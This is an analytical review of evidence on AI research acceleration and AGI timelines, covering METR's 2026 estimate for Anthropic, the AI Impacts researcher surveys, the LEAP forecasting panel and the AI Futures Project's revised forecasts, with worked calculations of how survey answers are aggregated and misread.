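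Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful test for such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that the company would be equally happy without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely for the models of April 2026. Probably few people who answer a quick poll make such a demanding comparison.

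### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Measuring the progress of the models themselves avoids the problem of self-reports. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its employees. METR's best estimate, presented in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

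The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to newer internal models that have not been released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

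METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the speed-up in progress. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If so, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by a further 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also derives 1.7 from METR's figures.

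The 80% figure is less certain than the doubling. METR could calculate the doubling from a series of scores, but to attribute most of it to AI, it had to judge what would have happened otherwise. Other changes can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Such models already existed during METR's baseline period, so they do not obviously explain a change in October 2025, but another new technique could have had a similar effect.

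Readers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

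There are reasons to take that judgement seriously. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept access to models from the companies. METR also criticised its host, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Many observers had also expected a different result. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

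The index itself is a harder problem, because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and abilities that are harder to test may have improved more slowly. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate could instead be too low, because the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work. The estimate covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show how far AI is speeding up research at OpenAI or Google.

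Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The company said in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

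### From faster progress to self-sustaining progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because their software gets better. Let $c$ and $s$ be the growth rates from these two sources. If total growth doubles while $c$ stays the same, software has to supply all of the increase, so its new rate $s'$ satisfies

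$$\frac{s'}{s} = \frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

Software must therefore improve 3 times as fast if compute and software contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments is unchanged, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the requirement to roughly 10 times. Cotra compares this to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is a much greater advantage than having ten times as many staff.

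Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the employees' figure of 12. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If compute and software contribute equally, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress implies between about 2.6 and 25 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Giving labour less weight than experiments would raise these figures further.

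A speedup from AI can also fade. In the growth model with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, software triples every year if research effort does. If AI then doubles research effort once and contributes nothing further, software progress doubles at first, but a year later it is only 1.2 times as fast as before, because researchers have reached the harder problems sooner. To keep progress at double the old rate, effort would have to grow ninefold each year instead of threefold. A lasting doubling is therefore a sign that AI's contribution keeps growing.

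Even that would not make progress self-sustaining. A company that buys twice as many chips can run twice as many AI agents without improving its models at all. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and the company may have added many of them just by using more computing power. For progress to sustain itself, better models would have to supply the extra effort on their own, which is the condition the threshold $r = 1$ describes under full automation. Anthropic is still some way from full automation. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

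METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues have brought their forecasts forward, largely because of METR's report. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed for an intelligence explosion. A single year of faster progress is consistent with either a one-time increase in speed or the start of a compounding one, and the scores of the next few models should help distinguish them.

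## Surveys of AI researchers

METR's estimate covers one company, and most AI researchers have never seen the data behind it. Surveys gather expectations from a far wider group, but the results can take a long time to appear. The newest large survey of AI timelines came out in September 2026, and its participants had answered in December 2024, almost a year before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Many participants in this and earlier surveys may have changed their minds since.

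### The newest forecast

The research group AI Impacts ran the December 2024 survey, the fourth in a series that began in 2016. It wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% responded, and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2042. Full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, reaches a 50% chance only by 2098.

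In 2016, surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, the 50% date was 2042, 18 years away. The wait had shortened by 27 years, eight because of the time that passed between the surveys and 19 because researchers changed their forecasts. Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

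Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents. This under-representation matters more for the claim about an intelligence explosion than for most questions.

### Surveys from 2008 to 2025

The earliest surveys were small polls of conference audiences. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at another Oxford conference when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2050. People who attend such conferences usually already think the subject is important, so neither poll shows what ordinary AI researchers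 thought.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013, made up of participants in two conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, but HLMI in this survey only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The most cited authors gave a later date, 2050.

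In 2016, AI Impacts changed the method by writing to everyone who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, whether or not they were interested in the future of AI. According to Grace and colleagues, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the same conferences in 2019, and 524 took part. Zhang's group defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast put its arrival at 2060, close to the 2016 result.

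AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and extended it to six venues in 2023.

| Answers collected | Participants | 50% chance of human-level AI, as each survey defined it | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Oxford conference | 35 | 2050 | Not asked |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040 | Not asked |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 2060 | Not asked |
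| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024, AI Impacts | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The first report on the 2022 survey, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059 for HLMI, and some later accounts repeat that figure.)

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The venues added in 2023 do not explain the jump, because participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of that year's sample and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole group.

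The jump also does not reflect a similar change in forecasts for particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and on average the 50% dates moved only one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that all the surveys included, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Participants seem to have based their HLMI dates on a general impression of how fast AI was moving, rather than on a count of the tasks that remained, and that impression changed dramatically when ChatGPT arrived.

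A 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with short timelines, since a researcher could believe that AGI needs one more important idea and that someone will have it by 2030. Journalists have often presented it as a rejection of short timelines.

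The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, which an international panel of experts writes every five years, found that limits on data and computing power had shifted the leading work towards reasoning and towards using more computation when a model answers. Some AAAI respondents might count this shift as the new idea they had in mind, while others would call it more scaling, and the 76% figure does not distinguish between these two groups.

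### Why the same event has two dates

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet in all four AI Impacts surveys, the forecasts for FAOL were 56 to 104 years later than those for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and a different 774 did so about FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap.

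Grace and colleagues list differences between the questions that might help explain why participants gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For example, only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a world war or a ban on AI research would therefore have a reason to give a later date for FAOL.

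The possibility of disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The FAOL forecast from the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A straight line between those points puts it at about 15% in 2047, the year the HLMI forecast reached 50%. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 15%, participants would have to think there was a 70% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent full automation by 2047.

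The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before answering about FAOL, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when machines could do it, so they reached the FAOL question with a specific hard case in mind. The HLMI question had no such lead-in, and participants could easily picture typical tasks instead of the most difficult ones. AI Impacts could test this by asking some participants the FAOL question without the occupation questions.

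The size of the gap also depends on the shape of the curves. The FAOL forecast rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI forecast does so over 20 years, or two points a year. If participants became five points more sceptical, the HLMI date would be two or three years later and the FAOL date about ten years later. The 69-year gap therefore reflects a large disagreement about probability, and the very flat FAOL curve widens it further.

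Most headlines leave out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). *2022 AI expert survey results* acknowledged that its headline figure left them out "biasedly". The FAOL answers may be the better forecast if naming an occupation that is hard to automate made participants think more carefully.

A third method in the 2023 survey comes out close to HLMI. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area and how far it had moved towards human-level performance in that time. Someone who has seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would need another 20 at the same pace:

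$$\text{years remaining} = \text{years worked}\times\frac{1-f}{f}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Each projection was for one area of AI, but HLMI depends on progress in the slowest area. The projections also did not account for acceleration, although 60% of participants thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it.

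### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each participant's answers and averaging the curves both require judgement. The choice of average can matter a great deal.

Suppose that three researchers think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 30 and 40 years. The simplest curve from the family that AI Impacts uses is

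$$F(t) = 1-2^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of years until that researcher's 50% date. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 17 years, although the middle researcher's own date is 30 years away. The first researcher is already almost certain of HLMI by year 17 and pulls the average up. Both figures are legitimate summaries. The average curve shows what someone who trusted all three equally should believe, while 30 years describes a typical member of the group. A newspaper that reports the 17 as what "researchers expect" has confused the two.

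Smaller decisions about how to process the answers also affect the results. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 it had used the latest year anyone else gave. It also excluded 555 answers that gave a milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible because a milestone only has to become feasible once. These answers came from 206 people, so some participants struggled with the format.

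The form of the question has a larger effect than any of this. In 2023, the fixed-years question produced an answer of 34 years and the fixed-probabilities question 17, and the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Respondents may take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years to mean that all three are reasonable horizons. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so the move towards earlier dates was real under either format.

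### What researchers said about an explosion

Because a date for HLMI doesn't indicate what happens afterwards, the AI Impacts surveys also include three questions about an intelligence explosion. Each participant answers one of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording.

AI researchers in one survey rated how likely the feedback argument is to be "broadly correct". The argument's key claim is that AI-driven research "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

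Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 9% thought the argument quite likely to be correct and 20% thought it likely. Another 24% gave it about an even chance, 24% called it unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. In total, 29% leaned towards the argument and 47% against it, with a margin of error of about five or six points on each figure. Because the argument uses the word "could", a participant might agree that a tenfold acceleration is possible without expecting one, so the share who expected an explosion may have been lower than 29%.

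The other two questions tell participants to assume that HLMI exists and ask for probabilities. The median answers were:

| Event after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

By the median answers, a rapid explosion is improbable but a slow one is more likely than not. Bostrom's 2008 scenario of weeks or hours falls well inside the two-year window, so the median answers imply at most a 10% chance of it. David Chalmers's argument allows decades for the same step, and the 60% answer comes close to supporting it. That reading is generous, however, because the survey counts machines as "vastly better" if they are vastly cheaper. A machine no cleverer than a good lawyer but a thousand times cheaper would qualify,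 though Chalmers would not call it superintelligent.

Researchers' odds of a rapid intelligence explosion after human-level AI have hardly changed over a decade, although they now expect human-level AI itself much sooner. Grace and colleagues report the same medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the chance of machines vastly better than humans within 30 years rose from 50% to 60% after 2016. Müller and Bostrom, using a less demanding definition of HLMI, had earlier found a median chance of 10% for superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years.

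That is reasonable up to a point. Better chatbots are evidence about how soon machines will match people, but they are little evidence about whether research speeds up once machines do it. The measurements that bear on this, such as METR's, came later. The stability could also mean that few participants had given the matter much thought. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and the survey took about 15 minutes. The economists' estimates have faults, but they are better evidence than several hundred quick answers for judging whether the returns to AI research are above or below the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

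Participants in 2023 expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher sooner than participants in 2016 had. They gave later dates than in 2016 for the other three named occupations, which were truck driver, surgeon and salesperson.

### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached did not take part. If they would have given different answers, the results could be badly off. Suppose that non-participants would on average have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 instead of 50%. The figure for everyone would then be

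$$0.15\times 50\% + 0.85\times 40\% = 41.5\%$$

and the 50% date would come at least four years later. With so many people missing, even a modest difference of opinion counts.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gives people with strong views about risk little extra reason to respond. In 2023, AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and sent several reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that the content did not drive people away. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both for all participants and for those who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is evidence against the view of some critics, who suspect that activists worried about AI inflate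 the estimates of risk.

This is a strong reply to the charge about activists, but it is less informative about timelines, because busy sceptics might ignore any survey about the future of AI, however vague the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined to take part explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research.

The known differences between groups are small and do not all bias the results in the same direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America, so their full participation would have made the forecast slightly earlier. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, but seniority had little effect on opinions about extremely bad outcomes. Sarma and colleagues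 note that surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This possible bias affects the whole field, so a higher response rate would not correct it.

Differences are much larger when participants sign themselves up. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who joined its forecasting survey in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 12 years earlier than the median in the newest AI Impacts survey of researchers. Some of that difference comes from the forecasting survey's definition of HLMI, which covered only cognitive tasks, not work such as wiring a house. But people who volunteer to forecast AI every year are also unusually interested in it.

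Before the speakers began at a public Harvard event about the dangers of AI, the audience gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Researchers in the 2023 survey had given an average of 16.2% on a nearly identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to small changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress. By December 2024, the researchers' median had risen from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio.

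Open questions can give the opposite impression. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4% response rate. Even with perfect sampling, the two results could both be true, because a person can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

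### How well researchers forecast

Participants' answers to the same question often differ by decades, so most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. An average of many poor guesses can still be accurate if the errors cancel out, as they do when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but they do not cancel out if everyone overlooks the same thing.

In 2023 researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model by itself. The coding systems of 2026 can do both, so those forecasts were about right or slightly too slow. The researchers' forecast for Millennium Prize problems was far too slow.

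Researchers misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for AI, as well as how quickly it would advance in mathematics. Grace and colleagues found that participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or prove publishable theorems. OpenAI's models produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026, so a 20-year lead would have required an AI bestseller in 2006. Proofs turned out to suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, which lets a system learn from its own attempts.

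This is a reason to expect human-level performance sooner than the surveys suggest in fields where results are easy to check, including much of programming and some AI research. Those fields also matter most for an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker reason to expect HLMI sooner, because HLMI also requires machines to master every physical task. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had underestimated its pace, though by less than superforecasters had.

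Researchers' opinions may have changed considerably since the last AI Impacts survey. In December 2024, 34% of its participants said faster progress would make them most optimistic, and 34% said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that, in a new survey in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not measure a trend, but the 2042 forecast may no longer reflect what researchers think.

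## Forecasting panels and how their forecasts have fared

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, and many of their questions have answers within a year or two, so researchers can see who changes their mind and whose forecasts come true. Most people who answer an AI Impacts survey, by contrast, do so only once, and a forecast for 2042 cannot be checked yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

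The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

AI Impacts invites everyone who has published at certain venues, whereas LEAP's organisers choose people policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes, and wrote out their reasons. On many questions they give a range as well as a central estimate, which let Murphy and colleagues compare how unsure each expert was with how much the experts disagreed. Individual uncertainty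 and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation, so knowing which expert to trust would remove only about half of the uncertainty.

In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected impact rose slightly in both groups, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

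### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

LEAP's eighth survey, or Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
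- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

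It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is

$$0.8\times 50\% = 40\%$$

The overall chance is 20% by 2039. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between the published figures. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the 50% date about seven years too early.

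The date is also later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained for HLMI, although LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. The difference is probably partly because LEAP reports the median answer, while AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves, so a few early forecasts can make its date earlier. LEAP members also had to predict when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after the first system meets the definition.

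The next two waves mainly asked how the effects of AI would differ between slow and rapid progress, and did not ask for a new AGI date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which closed on 7 July. In that wave, the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid. The panel gave its 2050 date before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof and before METR examined Anthropic.

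### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known early result was wrong as first published. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses the best human minds and completes years of research in months or less. The 23% was actually the average expert's estimate of the share of panel members who would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario described what had happened better than the slow or moderate one.

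A predicted vote share can be very different from a probability. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the share is then

$$0.10\times 90\% + 0.90\times 15\% = 22.5\%$$

That is almost exactly the published figure, from someone who thinks rapid progress is half as likely as the figure seems to imply.

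Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal analyzed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". The correction does not fix the data, because some participants probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the organisers can score the forecasts. He also said that the main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted the second, but asking for the probability as well would have solved the problem. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which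 may have led participants to expect more progress.

The Wave 8 question about AGI also depends on a future vote, but respondents estimated the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% figure is therefore a real probability, though it reflects beliefs about both AI and the panel.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research, the resulting systems speed it up further, and superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

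The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but the year by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance can be later. If someone gives 2027 a 25% chance and each later year 15% until the total reaches 100%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. Kokotajlo wrote in late 2025 that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

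At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates, which put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports these dates and attributes the delay to a more detailed treatment of limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo gave a simpler explanation, that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and put his own estimate at around 2030. In February 2026 the authors judged that actual progress was about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

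The forecasts then moved earlier three times:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's 50% date | Eli Lifland's 50% date | Main new evidence or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The December model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates based on coding speed and revenue |
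| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. At first it did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added results for new models and switched to an improved version of METR's test. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

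The importance of these two changes is easy to check. The best 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching three years of work takes about 12 doublings, and reaching one year takes 10.4. The wait is therefore

$$12\times 5.5 = 66 \text{ months before, and } 10.4\times 4\approx 42 \text{ months after.}$$

The date moves from late 2031 to late 2029, mostly because the doubling time is shorter. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than these because the authors expect each doubling to take less time than the last. They acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this, and that it is unclear whether an AI with any finite time horizon would count as an automated coder.

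In August the group therefore added two other methods, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. In its simple form, it assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

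$$5\times\log_2 19\approx 21 \text{ months,}$$

or until May 2028. If engineers were in fact only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be about a year later. If the gain doubled every ten months, it would be 21 months later.

The growth rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably exaggerate the gains. Lifland and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate. That is a good argument unless excitement about the newest models has increased the exaggeration. All three methods gave similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the assumptions for each.

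The August version also allowed for the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made a very fast explosion less likely, as Toby Ord's analysis would suggest. The authors now estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### The forecast for 2027

The November update appeared less than three months later. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

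METR's estimate for Anthropic was the largest single cause. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by this estimate, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a large contribution by November had been less than 4%.

They then forecast the rest in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out gave late 2027, while employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the median of these simulations, the superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027.

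Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Selecting from the simulated futures is especially risky here because few of them matched METR's estimate, which means the February date comes from the model's more extreme assumptions. The authors also could not work out with confidence why the model had been wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be much smaller than 1.7, and the case for moving the dates would be much weaker.

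Still, the authors were right to change their forecast considerably. An observation that is very unlikely under a model is a reason to distrust the model, and this one pointed to faster progress. It is less clear that everyone should move their forecast to 2027. As recently as August, Lifland had given the automated coder, an easier milestone, only a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. The title of the November update also refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027, and forecasting one requires a further assumption about the returns to research effort.

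### How LEAP's forecasts turned out

LEAP's experts have so far underestimated AI's performance on difficult tests. In summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a panel member, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

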